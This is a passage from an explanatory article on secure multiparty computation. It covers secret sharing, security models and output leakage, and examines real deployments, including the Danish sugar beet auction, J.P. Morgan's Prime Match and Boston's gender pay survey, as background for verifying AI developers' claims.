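# Real deployments of secure multiparty computation, and whether their conditions hold for verifying AI developers

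## How several parties can compute a result without showing their data

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1980s. Since 2008, organisations have used MPC for auctions, wage surveys, password checks, government statistics and bank analyses, often because the parties would not or could not pool their records. These deployments are also relevant to a newer proposal to use MPC for AI verification, which means checking that a developer's or a state's claims about its AI training, models or use are true. A developer or state under inspection may want to deceive the checker, so it matters what an MPC protocol protects against and what must be handled by other means.

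The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) gives the example of a statistics office that wants to compute a price index from the sales records of competing retailers, each of which wants to keep its prices from the others. The usual solution is a trusted third party, such as an auditor or statistical agency, that receives everyone's data and reveals only the result. This arrangement fails when the parties cannot agree on a third party, when the law forbids handing over the records, or when the parties fear that somebody will steal the pooled database.

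MPC replaces that third party with a protocol. Cryptographers define the protocol's security by comparing it with an ideal world. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes this as a world in which the parties give their inputs to a completely honest intermediary, who returns only the result. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than in the ideal world. Anyone considering MPC can therefore first ask whether a perfectly honest intermediary would solve the problem, because if it would not, MPC will not solve it either.

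The parties who supply data need not run the protocol themselves. A computing party is an organisation that runs one of the servers used for the calculation, and it may have no data of its own. Thousands of contributors can therefore rely on two or three servers.

### Adding numbers that no server can see

Many protocols rest on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing individually but that servers can compute on and recombine. Suppose firm A has a figure of 620 and firm B a figure of 415, and both want the total. All arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so a sum of 10,415 counts as 415. Firm A picks two random numbers, 3,817 and 9,254, and chooses a third, 7,549, so that the three add up to 20,620, which counts as 620. It sends one number to each of three servers. Firm B does the same with its figure, and each server adds the two numbers it has received.

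| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 3,817 | 9,254 | 7,549 | 620 |
| Firm B | 5,108 | 2,966 | 2,341 | 415 |
| Each server's sum | 8,925 | 2,220 | 9,890 | 1,035 |

The servers publish only the bottom row. Its three numbers add up to 21,035, which is 1,035 on the dial, the correct total. Server 1 has seen 3,817 and 5,108, which carry no information about the firms' figures. Even servers 1 and 2 together could not work out firm A's figure, because each possible value of the missing share would give a different figure, and all are equally likely.

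### Why multiplying and comparing cost more

Each server can do its part of an addition alone, but multiplication cannot be done entirely that way. The product of the two hidden figures is (3,817 + 9,254 + 7,549) × (5,108 + 2,966 + 2,341), which expands into nine smaller products. Each of the three servers can compute one of these from its own shares. The other six, such as 3,817 × 2,966, combine shares held by different servers, which may not show them to each other.

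The standard remedy uses shares of random numbers that the servers prepare in advance: a, b and their product c, none of which any server knows. To multiply x by y, the servers jointly reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. These disclose nothing, because a and b are random and serve only once. The product then follows from

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

With x = 6, y = 7, a = 4 and b = 9, the differences d and e are 2 and −2, and the formula gives 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42. Since d and e are now public, each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. But the servers had to exchange messages to reveal d and e, and each further multiplication uses up another prepared triple.

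Comparing hidden numbers is harder than multiplying them. A server cannot tell from a share of 8,925 whether the hidden number is large or small, so the servers must first turn the hidden numbers into hidden bits and then work through the bits with logical operations. Every AND of two hidden bits is itself a multiplication, so in a calculation with many comparisons, such as sorting a list or finding the highest bid, the servers can spend most of the running time exchanging messages.

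The United Nations handbook reports that database queries and statistical analysis can run up to 10,000 times slower than the same work on open data, while summations run much closer to ordinary speed. Those figures predate 2020, and protocols have improved since, but speed is still an obstacle. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, timed 25 protocols on comparison, sorting and two kinds of matrix arithmetic, and found that none was fastest in every case. For comparisons, a two-party method that goes back to Yao was the fastest in its class, but it sends 128 bits over the network for every bit of the calculation. When the researchers slowed the connection, a protocol with stronger protection against cheating was faster.

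### Semi-honest parties, malicious parties and collusion

The protection a protocol gives depends on how its participants may behave. Semi-honest security holds if every party follows the protocol, even if some try to learn from what they see. This guarantee is weak against a determined opponent, but Evans and colleagues describe a realistic use for it among organisations that will act honestly today but cannot promise that no intruder will later copy what their servers have stored.

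A protocol with malicious security keeps its guarantees even if some parties depart from it, for instance by sending altered shares to corrupt the result or to make another server reveal information it should keep secret. Such protocols add checks to each step, which increases running time and network traffic. Most still allow a cheating party to halt the computation, but they ensure that the honest parties either get the correct result or detect a problem and stop.

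Computing parties can also collude by combining their shares, which breaks secrecy once enough of them do it. In the addition example, all three servers would have to collude. Many faster protocols split a number differently, so that fewer shares are enough to recover it. For example, the secret can be the height at which a straight line of random slope crosses the vertical axis, with each server holding one other point on the line. A single point leaves every height possible, but any two points determine the line and reveal the secret. Such protocols assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the computing parties collude or cheat. With three servers, at most one can be dishonest.

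Other protocols keep the inputs secret as long as a single party remains honest. They are slower, and no protocol can guarantee that honest parties receive a result once half or more of the participants may be corrupt. De Viti and colleagues also found that honest-majority protocols scaled better as the inputs and the number of parties grew. Designers have good technical reasons to assume an honest majority, but whether that assumption holds for three particular organisations depends on their interests and legal duties, which cryptography cannot establish.

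### False inputs and revealing outputs

Two limits apply to every protocol described so far, including those with malicious security. The first is that they cannot ensure that the data a party enters are real. If firm A enters 900 instead of 620, the servers will return 1,315 and every check will pass, because entering a false number does not violate the protocol. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao wrote that the most a protocol can do is leave lying about one's input as the only way to cheat. An honest intermediary could not detect the lie either. Some protocols can check that an input carries a valid signature from whoever issued the record, but the input's truthfulness then depends on the issuer.

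The other limit is output leakage, or what the agreed result itself reveals about an individual input. Firm A can subtract its own 620 from the total of 1,035 to get firm B's exact figure, even though no server leaked anything. With a third firm in the sum, A would learn only the combined figure of the other two, unless one of them told it more. But if a firm joins between two rounds and the other figures stay the same, the difference between the totals is the new firm's figure.

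The United Nations handbook calls the two kinds of protection input privacy and output privacy. MPC provides input privacy. To get output privacy, the parties have to restrict what they publish or use another tool, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that no single record changes it noticeably. The noise makes the result less accurate, especially when there are few records.

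### How MPC differs from related techniques

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* that a customer could send encrypted data to a service provider, which would perform the calculation without learning the input or the output. This suits a single data owner who uses someone else's machine. When there are several owners, whoever has the key can decrypt everyone's inputs. The owners can divide the key among themselves, but then they are running a multiparty protocol again. Around 2018, Evans and colleagues estimated that homomorphic schemes able to handle any calculation were thousands of times slower than MPC in typical settings, but required much less traffic between the parties.

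A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program the processor's owner cannot inspect or alter, and it can report which program it is running. The parties send encrypted data to the enclave, which decrypts the data inside the chip and computes at close to normal speed. They must trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on the absence of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. MPC needs no special hardware but relies on the computing parties not to collude.

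A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim about hidden data is true, for example that a number lies within a permitted range, without revealing anything else. MPC instead computes a new result from data that several parties hold. The two are often used together, because some MPC protocols use zero-knowledge proofs to expose participants who break the rules.

### From the millionaires' problem to the first large use

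Yao introduced the subject with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth. In his solution, each has between one and ten million. Alice ends up with ten numbers, one for each possible fortune. Bob can recognise only the number for his own fortune, and Alice cannot tell which one that is. She leaves the numbers for fortunes up to her own unchanged, adds one to each of the rest and sends Bob the list. If Bob's number is unchanged, Alice is at least as rich as he is; otherwise he is richer. He then tells Alice the result.

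Bob could lie in that last step, but Yao then showed that a stronger protocol can make such cheating very unlikely to succeed. Another drawback was that the messages grow in proportion to the range of possible fortunes. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a method for any number of parties to compute any function. A year later Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that parties with private channels between them can compute any function securely without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. This security holds if fewer than half of the parties collude when all follow the protocol, or fewer than a third when some cheat.

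Practical systems lagged behind the theory by some twenty years. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose system, appeared in 2004 and took over seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. Evans and colleagues estimate that speeds have since improved by more than five orders of magnitude. Also in 2004, Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues built an MPC version of the Taulbee Survey, which covers university computer science departments, but it never ran on real data. In January 2008, MPC was used on real data in an auction of Danish sugar beet contracts. *Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) described the auction as the first large-scale and practical application of MPC.

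### Four questions to ask of each deployment

Many published uses of MPC are demonstrations, which show little about whether organisations need the technique or will keep using it. Each case should therefore be judged on whether the data were real, whether the cooperation had been blocked before, whether the result was used, and whether something simpler could have done the job.

Requiring real data already excludes many projects. Talviste applied the same requirement in a survey of practical applications, leaving out every prototype or simulation that ran on generated or public data. The requirement matters because using real data involves lawyers, missing values and people who may refuse.

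Organisations need MPC, rather than merely prefer it, when they could not cooperate without it. Evans and colleagues observed that organisations mostly used MPC for projects that would otherwise not have happened, and seldom to add privacy to projects that were already viable. One commercial exception is a company splitting its own login keys between two servers, so that a thief has to break into both. Because a single company owns the keys and no one was refusing to cooperate, this use is weak evidence on whether parties that distrust each other will work together.

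A result counts as used if somebody published it as a finding, used it to set a price, or repeated the computation because the previous round had been worthwhile. The simpler alternatives to MPC are usually an accountant under contract, an anonymised table or a secure enclave. If one of these would have satisfied everyone involved, MPC may still have been a sensible choice, but the deployment is not proof that it was necessary.

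## Finding a price from hidden bids in the Danish sugar beet auction

Danish farmers supply sugar beets under contracts that give them both the right and the obligation to deliver a certain amount. In 2008 several thousand farmers held such contracts, all with Danisco, the only company that processed beets in Denmark. For years the right to grow beets had belonged to the farm itself (Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, 2003), and growers could buy or sell it only by exception, under a scheme that Danisco had agreed with the growers' association, Danske Sukkerroedyrkere (DKS). Some farmers distrusted Danisco before the auction. In 2002 farmers' associations on the islands of Zealand and Møn complained to the Danish competition authority that the scheme would be an abuse of the company's dominant position.

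Then the European Union cut its support for sugar, which lowered the price of white sugar by 36% and the price of beets by about 40% between 2006 and 2009, according to *SIMAP Kontraktbørs* (Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues, 2008), an article in Danish by members of the team that built the auction. Danisco closed one of its three Danish factories, which left many growers nearby wanting to sell their contracts. In *Reallocating sugar beet contracts* (2007), Bogetoft, Boye and colleagues had already calculated that Danish production would fall by only 25% if the contracts moved to the farms that could use them best, although profits would still drop substantially.

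Danisco and DKS agreed to allow freer trade in contracts from 2006 to 2010, but there was no marketplace. Pagter, another member of the team, recalled in the talk *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business* that farmers had found each other through paper advertisements and personal connections. With around 3,000 potential traders, nobody could see how much was on offer at a given price.

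### Three auctioneers that somebody rejected

The economists proposed a double auction, in which many buyers and many sellers bid at once and all trade at a single price. Buyers state how much they would buy at each possible price, and sellers how much they would sell. As the price rises, total demand falls and total supply grows, and the price at which the two are equal is called the market clearing price. Somebody has to collect the bids to find this price, and each obvious candidate had a drawback.

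Danisco could not run the auction, because a bid shows how profitable a farm is. The company was renegotiating its contracts with the growers, including the pricing formula, and could have used the bids to press for lower prices. Bogetoft and colleagues added that even if Danisco never did this, farmers who feared it could bid differently and spoil the result.

DKS could not run the auction alone either, because Danisco administered the quantities in the contracts and some farmers had pledged their contracts as security for debts to the company. Danisco therefore wanted control over who ended up with the contracts. According to Pagter, the growers did not want Danisco to see the bids, but Danisco needed to verify them.

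That left an independent consultancy, which would have been very expensive. Even then, Danisco and DKS would have had to agree on who at the consultancy could open the bids and who would be liable for a leak.

The designers also considered a simpler technique from electronic voting. One party would receive encrypted bids, remove the names, shuffle the bids and pass them to a second party, which alone could decrypt them. The second party could not tell who had placed which bid, but it would see every bid in full, including what farmers would have done at prices other than the final one. A monopolist could in principle use that information when deciding what to charge for extra processing capacity. The designers rejected a secure hardware device because somebody must install, update and back up such a device, and the parties would have had to agree on procedures for it just as they would for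 an ordinary server.

They settled on three computing parties: Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the publicly funded research project to which the designers belonged.

### From the farmer's computer to three servers

Farmers logged in to Danisco's website for growers and received a browser applet containing the servers' public encryption keys. When a farmer typed in a bid, the applet split it into encrypted shares and sent them to a database. The three servers did not have to be online during bidding. The private keys for decrypting the shares were on password-protected USB sticks, each held by a representative of one of the three organisations.

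A bid contained thousands of numbers, one for every possible price. Encrypting three separate shares of each would have at least tripled the data, so the designers found a more compact method. Suppose one of the quantities is 6. The applet adds three random masks to it, say 3, 4 and 3, and sends the total, 16, to all three servers. Server 1 also gets the second and third masks, server 2 the first and third, and server 3 the first and second. Each server lacks one mask, so none can recover the 6.

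Each server then computes a point on a straight line whose value at zero is 6, without contacting the others. Server *a* multiplies each mask *i* by 1 − *a*/*i* and subtracts the results from 16. The factor is zero for the mask the server lacks, so the server doesn't need that mask. Server 1 computes 16 − 4 × ½ − 3 × ⅔ = 12. Servers 2 and 3 get 18 and 24, so the line rises by 6 at each step. In the real system, the applet generated all the masks for a bid from three short random keys. It had to encrypt only those keys, and the rest of the message was no longer than the bid itself.

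### Eight prices and three comparisons

Suppose farmers A and B want to buy contracts, C and D want to sell, and there are eight possible prices in kroner per tonne.

| Price | A buys | B buys | Demand | C sells | D sells | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 300 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
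| 500 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| 600 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| 700 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 110 |

Nobody sees this table. Each server has one share of every number the farmers entered, and it adds these up to get its shares of total demand and total supply at each price.

The servers then look for the highest price at which demand still covers supply. A binary search over the eight prices takes three comparisons instead of eight. The servers start at 500, where demand is 60 and supply is 90. They learn only that supply is larger, so the price must be 400 or less. At 300, demand is larger, which leaves 300 and 400. At 400 the two totals are equal, so the search ends. The servers can safely publish the outcome of each comparison, because anyone who knows the final price could work it out.

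Finally, the servers reveal what each farmer trades at 400 kroner: A buys 40 tonnes, B buys 20, C sells 25 and D sells 35. Danisco needs these figures to update the contracts. It does not learn that C would have accepted 200 kroner for the same 25 tonnes, or that A would have paid 500 for the same 40. Those figures would help a company about to renegotiate what it pays for beets.

To compare totals smaller than 8, for example, the servers can use the number 8 + demand − supply. It is at least 8 exactly when demand covers supply, and its binary form then has a 1 in the position worth eight. With a demand of 5 and a supply of 3, the number is 10, or 1010 in binary. With a demand of 3 and a supply of 5, it is 6, or 0110. Revealing this number would expose the gap between demand and supply, so the servers first subtract a large random number whose binary digits they hold only as shares, and reveal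 the difference. They then add the random number back in shared form, working out only the one digit they need. For 32-bit numbers, this took fewer than 20 rounds of messages, and fewer than 10 after a refinement, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method.

### The auction on 14 January 2008

Farmers could bid from 17 December 2007 until 7 January 2008. On 14 January the three representatives inserted their USB sticks, entered their passwords and started the computation on three ordinary laptops connected to one local network.

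The auction had 1,229 bidders, each of whom could offer to buy, sell or both, and 4,000 possible prices. Twelve comparisons can search 4,096 possibilities, so about 12 were enough to find a price. With ten times as many bidders, the search would still have needed about 12, because the number of comparisons depends on the number of prices. In an ordinary auction that looks for the highest bid, each extra bidder adds a comparison.

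The real computation was slightly more complicated than the example, because supply and demand seldom match exactly. A screenshot in ERCIM News' *Trading sugar beet quotas* shows a best available price of 199 kroner, with a demand of 2,349 tonnes and a supply of 2,057.44 tonnes. These volumes are far below those of the real auction, so the screenshot probably comes from a test. To handle such gaps, the servers searched for the highest price at which demand covered supply and the lowest price at which supply covered demand. If the two prices differed, the servers opened the bids at the margin and applied rules that the parties had agreed beforehand. Any marginal bids opened this way, and the quantities that farmers actually traded, did not stay encrypted, although Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues told Danish readers that bids would stay encrypted for ever.

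The published timings come from tests with random bids on the laptops used in the auction, because the team thought it improper to compute anything on the farmers' bids beyond what it had told the participants. In these tests, with 500 farmers or more, the servers spent longer decrypting shares than searching for the price. A full auction involved about nine million separate numbers. Some farmers' computers needed up to a minute to encrypt a bid. Two members of the team wrote in ERCIM News that the real computation lasted about thirty minutes, which is presumably a rough observation rather than a measurement.

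As a result of the auction, production rights for about 25 thousand tonnes of sugar changed hands.

### Why the designers assumed that nobody would cheat

The protocol had only semi-honest security. Bogetoft and colleagues reported that none of the three parties seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The parties wanted to avoid holding the data. If DKS or Danisco had stored the bids in readable form, it would have been responsible for any leak, and the two would have had to negotiate a policy on access and liability. Bogetoft and colleagues described semi-honest security as a way for an organisation to choose not to know.

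This was a reasonable judgment about three organisations that had to go on working together, but it left the farmers relying on the research project. Any two servers could recover every bid, so Danisco and SIMAP could have done it without DKS, the only party that represented the growers. SIMAP also helped write the software, including the applet that handled the bids before encryption. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation*, a notice from March 2008, mentioned that Danisco had collaborated on the application too. In it Peter Bogetoft, one of the economists, explained that with MPC each participant need only trust some of the others, or possibly only themselves. Trusting only oneself is possible in principle if every participant runs a server, but the farmers ran none.

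The designers also decided not to protect the system against dishonest bidders. A farmer who replaced the applet with his own program could have submitted numbers far too large for the system, which might have made the computation fail. The team worked out a defence but did not use it. The applet would have used masks of limited size, and the servers would have done their arithmetic with much longer numbers, so that a properly formed masked quantity could never exceed a known limit. The servers would have rejected anything above that limit, then checked on the shares that the quantities were positive and moved in the right direction as the price rose. The longer numbers would have meant sending more data, and every bid would have needed extra checks. A later section covers general methods of this kind.

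The team left it out because a cheating farmer would have had to reverse engineer the applet and make the server accept a substitute, only to disrupt an auction he presumably wanted to succeed. A bid that moved in the wrong direction could not have benefited him. The designers held farmers responsible for protecting their own computers from outside attacks.

Bidders could also have entered false prices, which MPC cannot detect, but the auction's rules discouraged this. In a large double auction, a single bid hardly moves the clearing price and mainly decides whether the bidder trades. A buyer who bids less than a contract is worth to him risks missing a purchase he wants, and one who bids more risks paying too much. Quantities were harder to falsify because sellers could offer only contracts that Danisco had on record, and the company printed the amounts on the bidding forms. A farmer who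 failed to sell had to grow the beets himself or face a claim for compensation. The market rules and Danisco's records therefore made the inputs fairly reliable.

### Did secrecy make the auction possible?

The history of the rejected auctioneers suggests that it did. Bogetoft and colleagues believed that a conventional auction could have led to very long discussions about access to the bids, which might have halted the project. The decision makers at Danisco and DKS told them in an interview that MPC had made the security policy easy to explain to farmers, since nobody would have access to the bids.

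The team also surveyed farmers online after they had submitted their bids. When asked whether keeping their bids confidential was important, 35% strongly agreed, 43% agreed, 18% did not know and 3% disagreed. In the fuller results that Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues published in Danish, 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality and 81% found that the exchange made it easy to trade contracts.

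These answers show that the farmers cared about secrecy, but not whether farmers would have stayed away without it. All the respondents had already decided to take part, and the team did not ask whether they would have bid through Danisco or an accountant. Neither article gives the number of farmers who replied.

Other evidence suggests that price and convenience mattered at least as much. The researchers wrote that the chance of getting a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was certainly a major reason for Danisco and DKS to try it. No nationwide market for the contracts had existed before, and the researchers were offering to build one for free. They also conceded that the consultancy may have looked expensive only by comparison with this offer, and that the experiment did not prove MPC commercially viable. They replied that the software had to be written only once and could then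 be reused for many auctions.

Danisco Sugar's *Kontraktbørs for sukkerroekontrakter* (2007), a notice sent to growers before the bidding opened, promoted the exchange as a simple way to trade at a fair price and did not mention secrecy. It compared the exchange to the one Danish farmers already used to trade milk quotas, a double auction that ran without MPC. Farmers who preferred private deals could still make them until 15 January.

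The notice also shows a gap in the secrecy. Farmers who had not registered for Danisco's online services received paper forms to fill in and post. The company asked for these early because somebody had to type them in, and that person, whom the notice does not identify, could read the bids. According to the team, most growers bid from their home computers, so this affected a minority. But some farmers evidently accepted that someone they did not know would read their bids.

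Two of the four questions set out earlier have clear answers for the auction. The data were real, and the parties used the result to set a price and transfer contracts. It is less clear that the need for secrecy had blocked cooperation, because the rules restricted trade until 2006 and farmers lacked a marketplace afterwards. Keeping the bids secret probably removed a dispute between Danisco and DKS that could have delayed or ended the project, but nobody tried using an accountant, so it is unknown whether one could have settled it.

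### Later rounds and an electricity auction

Danisco and DKS ran the auction a second time within the year. Pomcor's *Trip Report* on a 2011 meeting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted, from a talk by Tomas Toft, one of the cryptographers, that the auction had taken place every year since 2008. Danisco agreed in July 2008 to sell its sugar division to the German company Nordzucker, and announced the following March that the sale was complete (Danisco, 2009). The auctions continued after the sale, so the arrangement did not depend on one particular management.

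Antonsen wrote in *From theory to reality* that the auction ran every year until 2015, "when it was no longer needed", but she did not explain why the need had ended. She was writing for Partisia, which Ivan Damgård, one of the auction's cryptographers, co-founded to sell MPC. If her account is right, the auction ran for about eight seasons and stopped because of a change in the market rather than a technical failure or a leak.

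The team had hoped to reuse its software, and Pagter presented the idea of auctions as an online service, where customers would define their own auctions and servers at several cloud providers would find the winner. Talviste's 2015 survey describes one such service, Energiauktion.dk, through which small and medium-sized Danish companies bought electricity. It worked much like the beet auction, but its servers ran in Amazon's cloud and communicated over the internet rather than a local network.

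The move made the service easier to offer but weakened the case for trusting it. In the beet auction, the parties with opposing interests each had a server. If all the servers run in one company's cloud, that company has physical control of every share, and secrecy depends on how well the operators have protected their machines from it. Talviste noted that the public documentation gave no further technical details, so outsiders could not judge who the computing parties were or how independent they were. There is also no evidence that companies had refused to buy electricity through an ordinary broker. Energiauktion.dk shows that MPC could become a commercial service, but it provides little evidence about whether its customers needed it.

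### Matching stock orders at J.P. Morgan

A bank faces a similar problem when it tries to match clients who want to buy a stock with clients who want to sell it. If it finds a match, the clients can trade with each other without moving the market price, and the bank can offer them better terms. Otherwise they have to trade on the open market. But to be matched, clients have traditionally had to tell the bank which stock they want to trade and how much. Many fear that this information will leak and that other traders will move the price against them before they finish trading.

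*Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that lets J.P. Morgan find such matches without seeing the orders first. Clients submit their orders in protected form, and the protocol reveals information only if there is a match. If one client wants to buy 500 shares and another wants to sell 300, they can trade 300, the smaller of the two quantities. The central step therefore compares two hidden numbers, as in the beet auction, but the numbers are individual clients' order quantities rather than market totals.

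Prime Match has no independent servers. All messages pass through the bank, because the clients did not want direct connections with one another and the designers considered them impractical. The designers also allowed for worse cheating than the Danish team had. Their protocol for finding the smaller quantity has malicious security and needs only two rounds of messages. The stronger protection makes sense because a large bank's clients compete with one another and have more to gain from manipulating the process than a beet farmer had. But a client could still enter an order it does not intend to fill, to find out whether somebody is on the other side. The protocol would treat this order as valid, so only the bank's trading rules can discourage the practice.

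No law or contract had prevented clients from sharing their orders, and banks were already matching orders from willing clients. Prime Match was meant to attract reluctant clients and reduce the risk for the rest. It improved an existing service, whereas the beet auction created a new market.

*Prime Match* reported in 2023 that the system it describes was running in production at J.P. Morgan, and called it the first MPC system live in the financial world. All but one of the paper's authors were listed as working for the bank, so this is the bank's own account. The slides for the conference talk described the beet auction as a one-time application, although it had by then run for years. Polychroniadou has continued to work on the problem. *Indifferential Privacy*, by Polychroniadou, Chan and Agrawal, proposed a new way to match orders privately in dark pools, trading venues that hide orders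 from the public. The evidence that Prime Match was in use dates from 2023, and it is unclear whether the bank still runs it.

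## Adding up confidential company figures in Boston and Estonia

When Boston set out to measure the difference between men's and women's pay, the hard part was getting employers to submit their payroll figures. The computation was easy because a pay survey, unlike the Danish auction, needs little more than addition.

In 2013 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, set up a taskforce on women at work, which led to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Employers signed the 100% Talent Compact, pledging to examine their own pay for inequities and to report salary data anonymously, broken down by gender, ethnicity and job level. The council wanted better figures than the census, which relies on what people say they earn.

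The employers signed but did not hand over their data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, explains that businesses supported the study in principle but feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared payroll data. A table of pay by gender and race could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The third parties that the organisers asked to hold the data also feared litigation, both against the businesses and against themselves.

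Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, confirm that at first no third party would risk receiving the raw figures. They belonged to the Boston University team that eventually solved the problem. They quote Christina Knowles, the council's executive director, who recalled more than a year of fruitless discussions with experts. The university was already working with the city, heard about the deadlock and proposed MPC.

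Boston is a clearer case than the Danish beet auction of MPC allowing a project to go ahead. The Boston organisers looked for a trusted third party and the candidates refused, while nobody in Denmark had tried using an accountant. However, the evidence from Boston comes from people who were involved. The Open Data Institute interviewed members of the university and the council, but not the third parties that declined.

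### Masks in the browser

*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the original protocol. When the council opens a session, its web browser generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which only the council can use to decrypt it. The browser sends the public key to the university's server, and the council then emails a session code to the employers.

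Each employer opens a web page that looks like a spreadsheet and enters its total pay for each group of staff. The browser generates a random number, called a mask, for each figure, adds the two together, and sends the sum to the university's server. It also encrypts the mask with the council's public key and sends the encrypted mask to the same server, which stores it but cannot decrypt it.

Suppose five employers each enter what they pay their female technicians, in thousands of dollars, and the arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, as in the earlier example of secret sharing.

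| Employer | Real figure | Mask | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 840 | 7,412 | 8,252 |
| B | 1,310 | 9,036 | 346 |
| C | 455 | 2,958 | 3,413 |
| D | 2,075 | 5,381 | 7,456 |
| E | 990 | 8,647 | 9,637 |
| Sum | 5,670 | 3,434 | 9,104 |

The university sees only the masked figures, which are as random as the masks. When the session closes, the university's server adds them up and gets 9,104. The council's browser downloads this sum and the encrypted masks, but the council never sees the individual masked figures. The browser decrypts the masks, adds them up to get 3,434, and subtracts that from 9,104 to get the correct total, 5,670, which the university never learns.

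This is secret sharing with two shares, the mask and the masked figure. It suits employers with no technical training because they need only a browser and can submit at any time. The university's server is the only machine that has to stay online. An intruder who copied everything on it would get masked figures and masks he could not decrypt.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a newer program for the council that uses Shamir's secret sharing, in which each share is a point on a line or curve.

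### What if the university and the council collude?

In the original protocol, the university and the council could recover every employer's figures by combining what they had. For employer A, they would subtract 7,412 from 8,252 and get 840. A thief could do the same with a copy of the university's database and the council's private key. The council's browser saved that key on a local computer, and the council was responsible for destroying it afterwards.

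Lapets and colleagues considered having the server add each masked figure to a running total and then discard it. They pointed out that this would make collusion harder but not impossible. It would also have made it difficult for employers to correct an entry, because the server would no longer have the old figure to subtract.

Because the university's server delivered the web page that did the masking, a dishonest operator could also have altered the page to send the real figures. The protocol had only semi-honest security, which doesn't protect against such tampering. The team made its code open source so that outsiders could check it, but publishing the code cannot prove that the server delivers the same code to everyone.

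The team argued that semi-honest security was enough because neither organisation had a motive to cheat. The council wanted the study to succeed, and the university institute depended on its reputation for integrity. The protocol also relied on existing privacy law to keep them honest, since either organisation would take on legal liability if it obtained an employer's data. The same liability had scared off the other third parties.

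Jurisdiction mattered for the same reason. The team looked at a survey service built on Sharemind, a commercial MPC platform from the Estonian company Cybernetica. The three organisations running its servers were all outside the United States, so American employers might not have known what recourse they had if the three colluded. The team also built a prototype with VIFF, an open-source MPC framework, but it required two servers to be online at the same time, and the council had nobody who could set one up. The university could have run the council's server, but the team decided this would place too much trust in the university.

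Some employers still insisted that the university and the council sign non-disclosure agreements, even though neither could learn anything from the masked data. Lapets and colleagues suggested that a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable civil penalties would have protected the employers better.

### When a total gives away a company's figure

Even if nobody colludes, the published results can reveal an employer's confidential figures. Suppose only two employers in the study, A and B, have Asian women among their senior executives. A pays its Asian women executives $310,000 in total and B pays its own $540,000, so the council publishes $850,000. Each employer can subtract its own figure to get the other's. If B has only one such executive, A now knows her salary.

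The usual remedy is to publish a figure only if enough employers contributed to it. The Boston server did not let the council compute any result until at least five employers had submitted data. But this rule also counts submissions from employers with no staff in a particular category. Even with 70 employers in the study, a category could include staff from only two of them, and the server could not detect this because a masked zero looks like any other masked number.

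The council could find out how many employers are behind each total by asking employers to enter an extra number for each category, 1 if they have staff in it and 0 if not. The sum of these numbers is the count. The council would still see the 850, but could leave it out of its report.

Leaving out one figure may not be enough. If the report gives a total of 9,400 thousand for all Asian women, and the other job categories add up to 8,550 thousand, any reader can subtract to recover the missing 850 thousand. The council would have to leave out another category or merge executives with managers. If five employers have staff in the merged category, A can work out only a combined figure for the other four.

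Lapets and colleagues treated ease of use as part of the system's security, because a simpler system attracts more employers and the totals then reveal less about each one. They did not measure how much the results leaked, and suggested differential privacy as a topic for future work.

### Two years of preparation

Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the project took two years from idea to first use. The mathematics was simple, and most of the effort went into explaining it to employers and building something they could operate. The university and the council ran training sessions and workshops, and were still running them in 2023. The developers advise others to start with small trials, using invented data if necessary.

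The university covered part of the cost by providing its software engineers at a reduced rate. Once the system was working, it needed little maintenance, but each new session required preparation. If the council wanted to add a question, the university had to program it before the session opened, and nobody could change it during the session, which usually lasted two weeks.

The team chose a simple protocol partly because decision makers had to understand it before they would approve it. The remaining problems were mundane, such as incompatible browsers, user mistakes and the difficulty of finding a collection time that suited everyone.

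The secrecy that reassured employers also hid their mistakes. If an employer entered dollars in a form that expected thousands of dollars, it would ruin the total, and nobody could see whose entry was wrong. The web page therefore highlighted suspicious entries before the browser masked them. An employer that noticed its own mistake could resubmit until the session closed, and the server replaced the earlier entry. Once the session had closed, correcting an error was usually impossible.

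### A number too large for the system

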